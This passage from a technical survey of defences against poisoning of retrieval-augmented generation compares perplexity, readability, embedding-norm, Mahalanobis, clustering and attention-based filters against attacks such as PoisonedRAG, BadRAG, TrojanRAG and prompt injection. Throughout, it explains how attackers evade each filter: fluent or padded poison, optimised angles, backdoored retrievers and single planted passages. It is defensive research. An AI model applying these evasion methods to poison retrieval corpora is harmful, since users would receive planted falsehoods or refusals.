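A larger scoring model doesn't seem to help. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on NQ, RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG passages with GPT-2, 4.9% with a model of 560 million parameters and 6.6% with one of 1.3 billion.

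### Scoring single tokens

A short string can still go unnoticed in half a passage, so a defender can instead score only the tokens that an attacker most likely planted. GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) first uses the retriever's gradients, which show how sensitive the similarity score is to each token, to find the tokens that contribute most to the passage's match with the question. It then hides those tokens and has a masked language model estimate how probable each one was. A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a missing token from the words on both sides of it, whereas the models used for perplexity use only the words before it.

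The method relies on the attacker having chosen those tokens for their effect on the retriever. In a sentence about who wrote the theme for a television series, the word "theme" probably has a large effect on the retriever, but it also fits the sentence, so the masked model gives it a high probability. A token an algorithm inserts to raise the similarity score usually doesn't fit. In the 100-token example, suppose GMTP picks out the ten odd tokens and the masked model gives each a probability of about 1 in 3,000. GMTP's score then depends on those ten, and the ninety ordinary tokens no longer dilute it.

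If an attacker gets a passage retrieved by including an ordinary question in it, GMTP has little to detect, because the most influential tokens are normal words in a normal sentence. The published tests of GMTP don't cover this case. According to Kumar and Sahaym, those tests used attacks such as white-box PoisonedRAG and Phantom, with poison that doesn't contain the question verbatim. GMTP also needs the retriever's parameters, which an operator who rents an embedding service may not have.

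### Fluent poison

In the first test of perplexity against PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues found that a filter could catch most of the poisoned passages only by also flagging a large share of the clean ones. They suggest this is because, in the black-box version, both the false claim and the question in front of it are normal text. White-box passages were only slightly easier to detect. It is unclear which language model produced the scores, because Zou and colleagues say they computed perplexity with cl100k_base, from OpenAI's tiktoken library, which only splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities.

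Kumar and Sahaym repeated the measurement in 2026 with GPT-2, on the NQ passages that Zou and colleagues had released. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean retrieved passages, the filter missed every poisoned passage and flagged 0.5% of the clean ones, although its AUROC was 0.773. The poisoned passages were somewhat more surprising than a typical clean passage, but less so than the most surprising clean ones, which determine the threshold. Even at a 5% false positive rate, the filter missed 80.9% of the poisoned passages.

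On a medical corpus, the same kind of threshold missed only 6.2% of PoisonedRAG passages, with no false positives and an AUROC of 0.993. However, Kumar and Sahaym had regenerated these passages from the published template with their own generator, and they attribute the good result to the passages' wording. The filter missed 100% of the poison they regenerated for a financial corpus and 55.1% of the poison they regenerated for a legal one. A high detection rate on poison that the defender generated may only mean that the defender's generator produces awkward text.

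An attacker can also dilute awkward wording with padding. When Kumar and Sahaym lengthened the medical poison with sentences from clean documents, the perplexity filter's miss rate rose from 6.2% to 36.1%, and RAGuard's rose from 0% to 51.9%. Most of the poisoned passage was padding, so the average mainly reflected how fluent the padding was. When they shuffled the words of the padding, both filters caught every poisoned passage. Allowing 5% false positives lowered the perplexity filter's miss rate on the fluent padding to 9.2%, but RAGuard missed 69.4% at the same false-positive rate. RAGuard's comparison of a passage's two parts adds little if padding fills most of both.

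Attacks that make the generator refuse used to be easier to detect by wording. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, whole-passage perplexity missed 24.4% of such passages on NQ, and RAGuard missed 0.2% at a false-positive rate of 9.8%. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues developed a fluent alternative that aims to cause what they call a soft failure, an answer that sounds cooperative but contains no useful information. For example, the answer to a question about the origin of the song "Hotel California" discusses the song and then states that the sources conflict. The attacker adds one passage per question and otherwise needs only to submit questions and read the answers. With Contriever and Llama-2-7B, the attack caused soft failures on 96.7% of the NQ questions that the clean system had answered well, as scored by GPT-4.1 mini.

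Llama-2-7B was used to compute the perplexity of 236 to 275 poisoned and 477 to 495 clean passages per dataset. FiQA is a set of questions about finance.

| Dataset | Mean perplexity, clean | Mean perplexity, poisoned | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On FiQA, the poisoned passages were more fluent than the clean ones, so a filter that flags high perplexity would do worse than chance. Flagging low perplexity instead would raise the AUROC to 0.803, but it would remove the most fluent clean passages. The defender would also have to know in advance whether to flag high or low perplexity, because on HotpotQA the poisoned passages tended to have higher perplexity than the clean ones.

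The HotpotQA means are almost equal although the AUROC is well above chance. Most clean passages must therefore score below the poison, while a few very surprising ones raise the clean average. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those few would miss most of the poison. On NQ the AUROC is close to chance, but scores vary far less for poisoned passages than for clean ones, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 101.1. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether poison scores higher. In principle a defender could flag the narrow range around 12, but much ordinary prose probably scores there too.

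The choice of scoring model may have made the attack look harder to detect than it is. The poisoned passages came from runs with two sizes of Llama 2 and with Mistral-7B, and language models tend to assign high probability to text from themselves or closely related models. A different scoring model might separate the poisoned passages from clean ones somewhat better.

### Readability as a separate test

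A passage can have low perplexity, meaning that each token was fairly predictable from the ones before it, and still not make sense. An algorithm that always picks from among the likely next tokens can produce such passages. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, found them in the output of BEAST, an earlier method for generating adversarial text. They proposed a second kind of filter, which has GPT-4o rate the readability of each passage from 0 to 5.

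They also developed an attack meant to pass that filter. It builds a passage token by token, keeping the candidates that score well on both similarity to the questions and readability, with readability scored by a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker needs neither the retriever's parameters nor access to GPT-4o, and one passage can work for a class of questions, such as all those that mention a certain name.

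Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov compared the two filters on MS MARCO, with Llama-2-7B computing the perplexity. They set each threshold to catch 80% of the poison and measured the share of clean passages that the filter wrongly flagged:

| Poison generated by | Perplexity filter | Readability filter |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |

The readability filter was clearly better against BEAST and clearly worse against the attack that optimises for readability. The perplexity filter wrongly flagged a similar share of clean passages in both cases. The sample may have been only 30 clean passages, since all four percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth. Even if a filter wrongly flagged none of 30, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 10%.

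A filter with a false-positive rate of 63.3% removes about three of every five clean passages retrieved, so the system loses much of the benefit of retrieval. Even at a rate of 13.3%, filtering at ingestion would mean rejecting or reviewing 1.2 million of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. The readability filter also requires a call to a large model for every passage.

### What to expect from a wording filter

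A wording filter is fast enough to run over a whole corpus. Kumar and Sahaym found that GPT-2 took half a second per question to score ten passages, or about 50 milliseconds each. At that speed, an ordinary desktop processor would need about a day and a half to score the 2.7 million passages of NQ, and afterwards the operator would have to score only new or edited ones. Scoring parts of a passage separately takes about as much computation as scoring it whole, so there is little reason to use only the whole-passage average.

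A perplexity filter is likely to catch passages that consist largely of optimised tokens, but not a false claim in good prose. Attackers lose little by writing good prose, since black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded about as often on NQ as the white-box version. The perplexity of clean documents may also fall as more organisations draft text with language models, so an operator would need to remeasure the clean distribution from time to time.

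The perplexity of clean passages also varies with the type of document. Tables, program code, lists of names and badly scanned pages can have high perplexity without any attack, and a single threshold for a mixed corpus will flag them first. Separate thresholds for each type of document would reduce these false alarms. To estimate the miss rate, the operator needs test poison as fluent as the real attacks, preferably from several writing models, because awkward test passages would make the filter look far better than it is. The filter checks only wording, so passing it is no evidence that a passage's claims are true.

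## Checking embeddings, singly and across the retrieved set

A fluent false claim that passes a wording filter may still have an unusual embedding. The retriever ranks passages by their embeddings, so an attacker has to get a passage's vector close to the question's vector, and this can leave a measurable trace. A defender can examine a single passage's vector, which is possible at ingestion, or compare the vectors of all the passages retrieved for a question.

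### The length of the vector

When a retriever scores by dot product, the score is a product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$f_Q(q)\cdot f_P(p) = \|f_Q(q)\|\,\|f_P(p)\|\,\cos\theta$$

The double bars denote a vector's length, or norm, and $\theta$ is the angle between the question and passage vectors. The question's norm is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A passage can therefore rank higher if its vector points closer to the question's direction or is longer.

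An attacker who targets one question can make the angle small by writing about that question, but this doesn't work when one passage has to be retrieved for many different questions. Suppose the embeddings of 25 questions all have norm 1 and are at right angles to one another. A passage equally close to all of them has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ with each. If the best clean passage for a question has a cosine of 0.6 and a norm of 1.5, it scores $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$, and the attacker's passage needs a norm above 4.5 to beat it. The embeddings of real questions are closer together than this, but Zhong and colleagues give the same explanation for the large norms of their optimised passages, which stood out from Wikipedia text when Contriever embedded both.

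A defender could flag every passage whose embedding has a norm above some threshold. Zhong and colleagues instead tested clipping, which shortens any embedding longer than a fixed limit to that limit without changing its direction, so the defender doesn't have to decide which passages are poisoned. They used Contriever on NQ and counted an attack as successful if at least one adversarial passage reached the top 20.

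| Limit on the norm | Attack success | Retrieval accuracy without attack (top 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Limiting the norm of passage embeddings to 1.75 nearly eliminates the attack and lowers retrieval accuracy by 3.3 points. However, the attack optimised these passages against a retriever without clipping. An attacker who expected a limit could instead optimise the angle between the passage and question embeddings, especially for a narrow group of questions, and Zhong and colleagues warn that such attacks may be harder to detect by norm. BadRAG still had some success under cosine similarity, which ignores norms.

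In the same experiments, passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised against one retriever almost never worked against another. Even between Contriever and a further-trained version of it, under 0.5% of the attacks carried over, and none of the Contriever passages worked against BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by shared words. A passage that ranks near the top with one retriever but far down with another is therefore suspicious. This check could catch optimised passages, but fluent poison that discusses the question would probably rank well with both retrievers.

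The norm test doesn't work with every retriever. Many encoders scale all their vectors to length 1, and Kumar and Sahaym, who used one of these, note that the test then has no effect. Even without this scaling, poisoned and clean texts don't always have different norms. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the test effective with Contriever but not in general. They suggest that Contriever is a special case because it gives longer texts vectors with larger norms, unlike the biomedical retriever MedCPT. With Contriever, a norm test may therefore partly measure text length.

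In a supply-chain attack such as TrojanRAG, the attacker backdoors the retriever as well as poisoning the corpus. Whoever trains the retriever can make it embed certain trigger questions very close to the poisoned passages. The angle between question and passage is then small, and the passage's norm can be ordinary, so clipping the norm wouldn't help.

### Unusual directions

A vector of ordinary length can still point in a direction that clean vectors rarely take. Clean embeddings vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, clean passages plotted on a map might have a standard deviation of 2 km east to west but only 0.2 km north to south. A passage 1 km north of the center would then be five standard deviations out, while a passage 2 km east would be only one, despite being farther away.

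The Mahalanobis distance measures displacement in this way, relative to the usual spread in each direction. Xian and colleagues score each passage by a version of its square:

$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma_\beta^{-1}(x-\mu), \qquad \Sigma_\beta = (1-\beta)\,S + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $x$ is the passage's embedding, $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance matrix of a reference set of clean embeddings, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\beta = 0$, the passage to the east scores 1 and the one to the north scores 25. A positive $\beta$ mixes in the average variance, $\mathrm{Tr}(S)/d$, so that a direction that looks almost constant in a modest sample doesn't dominate the score. This also weakens the signal, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the two scores become 1.1 and 4.2.

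Xian and colleagues studied poison that consists of a question followed by the text the attacker wants to plant. They found that adding text moves the embedding almost at right angles to the question's own vector, so the dot product with the question hardly changes. With Contriever, a question's dot product with itself averaged 2.95, and adding text changed this by only 0.05 to 0.13. The clean passages that Contriever retrieved from medical textbooks were much further away, at about 70 degrees to their questions, and their dot products were only 15% to 28% of the question's dot product with itself. This kind of poison therefore sits in a region that clean passages seldom reach. With MedCPT, the clean passages were closer to their questions, at 41 to 53 degrees.

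Their detector flags a passage that scores above the 95th percentile of the clean reference set. Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection in almost all cases across three medical corpora and three retrievers. The detector also caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG passages. However, the geometric explanation depends on the copied question, so it gives little reason to expect the detector to catch poison without one. The reference set consists of clean documents for the questions the operator wants to protect, and an operator may not know which questions an attacker will choose. The detector also computes its threshold from the same documents as the mean and covariance, so new clean documents would probably exceed it more than 5% of the time.

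A later, unpublished submission by Xian and others proposed a related detector called Directional Relative Shift (DRS). As Kumar and Sahaym describe it, DRS finds the directions in which clean embeddings vary least, measures how far a passage shifts along them, and flags the passage if the shift exceeds the 99th percentile for clean passages. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented DRS in 2026 and tested it on PoisonedRAG passages, using a small 384-dimensional encoder and ten candidate passages per question.

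| Corpus | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Miss rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 70.0% | 3.5% | 63.5% |
| Financial | 83.3% | 9.4% | 90.4% |
| Legal | 81.6% | 12.8% | 89.7% |
| NQ | 85.4% | 15.4% | 97.0% |

On NQ, DRS caught 14.6% of the poisoned passages and flagged 15.4% of the clean ones, so it did no better than flagging at random. It separated the two usefully only on the medical corpus, where it still missed most of the poisoned passages.

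These figures don't directly contradict the near-perfect ones, which Xian and colleagues obtained with the Mahalanobis detector, other retrievers and reference documents chosen to match the questions. But the re-implementation does show that a detector built on the same idea can fail badly in another setting. Its nominal false-positive rate was 1%, but the actual rate averaged 10.3%.

Part of the difficulty is that such a detector needs a lot of clean data. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym fitted DRS to 199 clean documents. A sample of that size can vary in at most 198 directions, so at least 186 of the 384 looked constant, and any new document, clean or poisoned, shifted along some of them. That version flagged 94.5% of the clean medical passages. The corrected version used at most 500 documents to find the directions, which is still only about 1.3 per dimension, so DRS might do better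 with more. It takes under half a millisecond per question, and an operator with a large corpus could use a much bigger reference set if enough of the corpus is known to be clean.

### Passages that resemble each other

A poisoned passage that looks ordinary alone may stand out beside others from the same attack. PoisonedRAG's five passages for a question are all short, come from the same prompt and support the same false answer, but they aren't copies of one another. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on NQ, a filter for exact and near duplicates missed 67.8% of them, with 0.5% false positives. It missed 98.9% after Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from the passages. Detecting the group requires a looser measure of similarity.

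TrustRAG begins with a clustering stage of this kind. It embeds the retrieved passages and divides them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each passage to the group with the nearest average and recomputes the averages until the groups settle. It then removes passages that resemble each other too closely, using fixed limits of 0.88 for the similarity of embeddings and 0.25 for overlap in wording. (In a later stage, the generator compares the surviving passages with its own knowledge.)

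*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned. It bases the estimate on the distinctive terms that passages share and the sizes of the groups that form when it repeatedly merges similar passages. It then removes that many passages, taking those closest to the rest. When poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones by four to one, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate on a Gemini model from 89% to as little as 2%. The rate was still 69% with RobustRAG, which has the generator answer from each passage separately and combines the answers. The four-to-one ratio favors a detector that looks for a large group of similar passages and is hard for a method that trusts the majority. The attack success rate also doesn't measure how many clean passages the filter removed.

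Kumar and Sahaym measured this with their own versions of both filters, on a mix of PoisonedRAG and clean passages. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Corpus | TrustRAG clustering stage | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.0% / 14.9% | 4.5% / 2.5% |
| Medical | 0.0% / 1.4% | 0.0% / 5.5% |
| Financial | 0.9% / 66.5% | 8.1% / 11.9% |
| Legal | 0.4% / 14.7% | 33.9% / 2.9% |

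TrustRAG caught almost all the poisoned passages, but on the financial corpus it also removed two-thirds of the clean ones. Passages from financial reports probably share so much vocabulary and layout that they exceed similarity limits suited to encyclopedia text. TrustRAG uses the same limits for every corpus.

### A rerun of the released code

A re-implementation can differ from the original in ways that change the result, as the first attempt at DRS did. Kumar and Sahaym therefore also ran the official TrustRAG and RAGDefender code, unchanged, on the NQ passages that Zou and colleagues released with PoisonedRAG. The test used 100 target questions with five poisoned passages each. In one version, the filters received ten passages per question, the five poisoned ones and the five clean ones that Contriever ranked highest. In the other, they received only the top five of those ten, which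 is closer to what a system with $k = 5$ would give them.

The cells below give results for passages that begin with the target question, as PoisonedRAG inserts them, and then for the same passages without the question.

| Filter | Passages received | Poison removed | Clean removed | Poison left per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Ten | 99.6% / 98.0% | 12.2% / 12.2% | 0.02 / 0.10 |
| TrustRAG | Top five | 99.0% / 85.0% | 9.5% / 7.7% | 0.05 / 0.36 |
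| RAGDefender | Ten | 88.4% / 83.0% | 5.2% / 7.0% | 0.58 / 0.85 |
| RAGDefender | Top five | 71.4% / 59.6% | 23.8% / 24.6% | 1.37 / 0.97 |

With ten passages, deleting the question makes little difference. The false claims still resemble one another, and neither filter looks for the question itself. (Padding the passages is another matter, and a later section describes how it defeated TrustRAG.)

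TrustRAG's results for the top five look almost as good, but when the poisoned passages began with the question, it left the generator with no passages at all on 84 of the 100 questions. Poison had filled all five places for 86 questions, and TrustRAG recognised the group and removed it. The low rate at which it removed clean passages means little here, because the average top five contained 4.79 poisoned passages, which left only about 21 clean ones across all 100 questions.

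An empty context is better than a false one because the generator can decline or answer from memory. But the user gets no benefit from retrieval, and an attacker who wanted the system to refuse has succeeded. Retrieving more passages than the generator needs, as RAGuard and GuardRAG do, would help. With ten retrieved passages, TrustRAG removed nearly all the poison and kept about 4.4 of the five clean passages, though an attacker could respond by inserting ten poisoned passages.

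Deleting the question from the poisoned passages made them harder to retrieve. On average, 2.40 of the top five passages were then poisoned, and all five were poisoned for only 14 questions. Both filters removed a smaller share of the poisoned passages that were still retrieved, presumably because each had fewer similar passages to compare.

### How often the poison forms a majority

The earlier argument from influence assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the retrieved set. Even an attacker who controls a tiny share of the corpus can control a majority of that set, because retrieval concentrates the poisoned passages. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how often this happens with three poisoned passages per question, $k = 5$ and 1,000 NQ questions, over four repetitions. Qwen2.5-7B both wrote the poisoned passages and generated the answers.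 At least one poisoned passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did, forming a majority, in 52.9%.

These figures favor the attacker because the poisoned passages skipped the first retrieval step. BM25 selected 50 clean passages, Li and colleagues added the poisoned ones to that list, and Contriever then picked the best five. When they put the poisoned passages in the corpus instead, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases, and all three did in 19.9%. Three passages are a majority of the five, so a defence that follows the majority would still favor the attacker's answer on about one question in five.

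In the main experiment, the attack succeeded against RobustRAG 22.8% of the time when one poisoned passage reached the top five, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Two can be enough because the clean passages often don't agree on an answer, so two poisoned passages that do may form the largest group. RobustRAG's formal guarantees don't cover these cases.

### Measuring a coordinated group

Li and colleagues developed a filter called CoordGuard that treats close agreement as a reason for suspicion. It looks for a group of passages that are close both to one another and to the question, as follows:

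1. An encoder, which need not be the retriever, embeds the question and the retrieved passages.
2. For each pair of passages, the filter multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question. A pair gets a high value only if both passages are relevant.
3. It subtracts the median of these values and divides by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median.
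4. It links every pair whose result exceeds 1. Passages connected by links form a group.
5. It scores each group by the average similarity within it, times the average similarity to the question, times the logarithm of one plus the group's size.
6. It removes the group with the highest score. In a more cautious version, it does so only if that score exceeds a threshold set on clean retrieved sets.

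In an invented example, three of five passages are poisoned, and after step 2 the ten pairs of passages have values of 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.66, 0.64, 0.63, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.55. The median is 0.635 and the median absolute deviation is 0.04. The three highest values, which belong to the pairs of poisoned passages, become 4.4, 4.1 and 3.9, while the next becomes 0.6. The filter links the three poisoned passages and removes them.

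Step 3 compares each pair only with other pairs in the same retrieved set. By definition, at least half of the values lie one median absolute deviation or more from the median, and usually some of those lie above it. Almost every retrieved set therefore contains a group, attacked or not. Without a threshold on the group's score, CoordGuard removed passages on 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones, an average of about two and a half passages out of five. It would therefore be useless for detecting whether an attack has occurred, but it is useful for choosing which passages to remove.

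For the main comparison, Li and colleagues report attack success only on exposed questions, those for which at least one poisoned passage reached the top five. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly without an attack. CoordGuard used either Contriever or e5, both general-purpose embedding models, as its encoder.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success on exposed questions |
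|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| TrustRAG clustering stage | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| CoordGuard without threshold (e5) | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard without threshold (Contriever) | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| CoordGuard with threshold (Contriever) | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| No retrieval | 15.5% | 13.8% |

The e5 version has the lowest attack success of any filter in the table, but it lowers clean accuracy by 13.6 points. Without any retrieved passages (last row), the generator answered 15.5% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer 13.8% of the time, since the same model had made up that answer as a plausible mistake. Retrieval adds 17.3 points of accuracy on clean questions, and the filter keeps only 3.7 of them. On NQ, running CoordGuard with e5 is not much better than turning retrieval off.

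The choice of which passages to remove does matter, however. When Li and colleagues removed as many passages as CoordGuard does, but at random, the attack succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 13.8% with CoordGuard on the same questions. Random removal eliminated all the poison in 20.7% of attacks, while CoordGuard did so in 83.0%.

Removing the poison also rarely restored the correct answer. The filtered system correctly answered 21.0% of the questions on which the attack had succeeded and gave a different wrong answer to 60.8%. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%, but the lower-ranked passages in that experiment contained no poison by design.

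CoordGuard is more practical with a threshold, which reduced clean accuracy by 1.3 points and attack success from 57.6% to 33.1%. A lower threshold gave 30.2% clean accuracy and 26.7% attack success, both slightly better than TrustRAG. The whole check took about 33 milliseconds per question on the researchers' server. The version without a threshold had a similar effect with a newer generator, Qwen3.5-9B, reducing attack success from 52.8% to 14.5% when using e5. Li and colleagues didn't test larger generators.

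### Honest sources also agree

Clean accuracy falls because good evidence often forms the same kind of group. Suppose three encyclopedia passages say that Lalo Schifrin wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*, while the other two retrieved passages discuss the films. The three are close to the question and to one another, so CoordGuard removes them and leaves the two that don't contain the answer. Li and colleagues found that this caused 80% of the lost answers on clean NQ questions. Near duplicates caused only 1%, so removing duplicates first would barely help.

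The embeddings don't show whether the passages agree. When Li and colleagues had the three poisoned passages support the false answer with unrelated and conflicting evidence, a group still formed in 94.5% of cases, and in 94.4% when each passage gave a different wrong answer. Passages about the same subject that address the same question have similar embeddings, whatever they claim. If one passage credited a theme to Schifrin and another credited it to Williams, their embeddings would probably be similar too.

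The scores of clean and attacked sets overlap a great deal. Across seven encoders, the AUROC for telling attacked sets from clean ones ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. When Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the version using the e5 encoder acted on 10% of clean sets, it acted on 51% of attacked ones.

The loss of accuracy depends on how a corpus spreads its evidence across passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from different passages, the e5 version without a threshold reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. The loss would presumably be much larger for a corpus of syndicated news or successive editions of one manual, because almost every correct answer would come from a tight group of passages. Retrieving more passages can also increase the loss. With $k = 20$, CoordGuard removed an average of 15.8 passages, and clean accuracy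 fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

### One passage has nothing to match

Methods that compare embeddings across the retrieved set need at least two poisoned passages in it. They have no group to find when an attack inserts only one passage per question, as CorruptRAG does (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*), or when it inserts several but only one is retrieved.

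Li and colleagues tested this by keeping the question and the clean evidence the same and changing only the number of poisoned passages. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 48.4% of the time with one poisoned passage, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three. With the e5 version of CoordGuard and no threshold, those rates fell to 21.3%, 6.7% and 8.1%.

CoordGuard removes about half of the retrieved set on most questions, and removing half at random would eliminate a lone poisoned passage about half the time, so the reduction from 48.4% to 21.3% doesn't show that the filter can detect one. When the filter does remove a lone poisoned passage, it has probably linked it to clean passages on the same subject, which it then removes too. RobustRAG has the opposite pattern, since it resists one poisoned passage fairly well but fails against two or three. An operator who doesn't know how many passages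 an attacker will plant has a reason to use both kinds of defence, although in these tests each one alone, without a threshold, already lowered clean accuracy by more than 7 points.

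## Checking which passages drive the answer

If an attacker plants only one passage, the defender can't look for a group of similar passages, but by the influence argument that passage should contribute far more to the answer than any clean one. Measuring each passage's contribution requires running a language model on the retrieved set, which is slower than comparing embeddings, and usually requires access to the model's internal values.

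### Attention as a score

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. For each new token, it gives every earlier token a weight, including those in the retrieved passages, and uses the weights to combine information from them. These attention weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each attention head computes its own set of weights, and the model has several heads in each of its dozens of layers.

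Choudhary and colleagues turn the weights into one number per passage, the Normalized Passage Attention Score:

1. They average the weights over all heads and layers. This gives one value $A[i,j]$ for the attention that answer token $i$ pays to prompt token $j$.
2. For each passage $p$, they pick the $\alpha$ tokens that received the most attention and add up their values over the whole answer:

$$\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(p) = \sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \in \mathrm{Top}_\alpha(p)} A[i,j]$$

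3. They divide each passage's score by the total for the retrieved set and express the result as a percentage.

With ten passages, the average score is always 10%. Choudhary and colleagues tried $\alpha = 5$, $\alpha = 10$ and a version that counts every token. A small $\alpha$ prevents a long passage from getting a high score just because it has more tokens.

In the Sagrada Família example, a few tokens of the poisoned passage, including "3" and "6", received more attention than many of the clean passages did in total. Across successful attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the most-attended token in a poisoned passage received 2.6 to 6 times as much attention as the most-attended token in a clean one, depending on the model and dataset. The answer contains the false claim, and usually only the poisoned passage contains the matching words.

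### The Attention-Variance Filter

If one passage has a much higher score than the others, the scores have a high variance. The Attention-Variance Filter uses this as follows:

1. It runs the generator on the retrieved set and sorts the passages by score. Models tend to pay more attention to text near the end of the prompt, and sorting reduces this effect.
2. It runs the generator on the sorted set and computes the scores and their variance.
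3. If the variance is at most 26.2, it stops and keeps the remaining passages.
4. Otherwise it removes the passage with the highest score and returns to step 2.
5. It also stops once it has removed as many passages as the defender assumes an attacker could have planted.

The threshold of 26.2 is the mean variance of clean retrieved sets plus one standard deviation. Choudhary and colleagues calculated it on RealtimeQA with Llama 2, counting every token, and used it for all models, datasets and values of $\alpha$.

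Suppose one of ten passages has a score of $x$ per cent and the other nine share the rest equally. The variance is then

$$\frac{(x-10)^2}{9}$$

The filter removes the passage when the variance exceeds 26.2, which happens when $x$ is above about 25.4%, or about two and a half times an equal share. For example, the variance is 11.1 at $x = 20\%$, so the filter removes nothing, but it rises to 44.4 at $x = 30\%$, and the filter removes the passage.

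An attacker with several poisoned passages can stay below the threshold more easily. If $m$ of the ten passages have equal scores of $x$ and the clean ones share the rest equally, the variance is $m(x-10)^2/(10-m)$. The filter then acts only above these scores:

| Poisoned passages | Score of each | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 65.1% |

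Four poisoned passages can therefore receive almost two-thirds of the attention without triggering the filter. Clean passages rarely have equal scores, so the filter would usually trigger at a somewhat lower share. Choudhary and colleagues report that when four of ten passages were poisoned, PoisonedRAG succeeded against the filter 32.7% of the time on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, averaged across models.

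The threshold also depends on $k$. With five passages, an equal share is 20%, and a single passage triggers the filter at 30.2%, only 1.5 times that share. An operator who uses $k = 5$, as most poisoning experiments do, would need to measure a new threshold.

### Results with one poisoned passage in ten

In their main tests, Choudhary and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset, ten passages retrieved from Google Search and one poisoned passage at a random position. They tested PoisonedRAG and a prompt-injection attack, which uses a passage containing an instruction to give the target answer. The table gives attack success rates before and after filtering, with every token counted, averaged over RealtimeQA, its multiple-choice version and NQ.

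| Generator | Prompt injection | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27% → 5% | 21% → 7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 75% → 10% | 17% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% → 4% | 20% → 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled version) | 28% → 11% | 11% → 7% |
| GPT-4o | 29% → 8% | 19% → 6% |

With no defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded much less often here than in its original tests because only one of the ten passages was poisoned. On NQ it succeeded at most 11% of the time, so the filter had few successful attacks to prevent.

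The defender who won 78% of the distinguishability games used the variance of these scores. The filter receives only one set, and it removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence (94% for prompt injection and 78% for PoisonedRAG). These filter results cover only Mistral-7B and Llama 2.

The filter removed a passage from about 24% of clean sets on average, but the share varied by dataset. It was 9% to 11% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA, 24% to 26% on RealtimeQA and 36% on NQ. Because the filter could remove at most one passage in ten here, it removed between 0.9% and 3.6% of clean passages. With the threshold raised from 26.2 to 40, which corresponds to one passage with 29% of the attention, it still removed a passage from 17% of clean sets on average.

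These removals lowered accuracy on clean questions by an average of 4 points across the five models, from 62.5% to 58.5%. The drop was larger when the passages came from Wikipedia and the score included only the top five tokens. In that setting, accuracy on NQ fell from 59% to 43% for Mistral-7B and from 46% to 34% for Llama 2.

Counting every token avoided that loss but made the filter much weaker. With Llama 2 and passages from Wikipedia, prompt injection succeeded 45.6% of the time on NQ, compared with 6.4% when the score used five tokens. Wikipedia passages are usually much longer than the injected instruction, which was about 150 characters, so they probably received more attention because they had more tokens. An operator whose passages vary in length would do better with a small $\alpha$, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat.

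The double-length PoisonedRAG passages seem to have been easier to detect because of their length. When the score counted every token instead of only the top five, the defender in the game identified the corrupted set 82% of the time, up from 67%. For prompt injection, whose passages were no longer than clean ones, the rate fell from 86% to 81%.

A much simpler rule did almost as well as the attention filter against PoisonedRAG. Choudhary and colleagues ranked the passages with the ColBERTv2 reranker and always removed the one it ranked most relevant to the question. Averaged over three models and three datasets, PoisonedRAG then succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 6.8% with the attention filter. The simple rule did better against prompt injection, whose passage contains the question (4.2% compared with 7.8%), but worse against RAG Paradox, another attack that plants false claims (11.1%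 compared with 3.7%). However, the rule also removes the most relevant passage when none of them is poisoned, and the researchers don't report how this affects accuracy.

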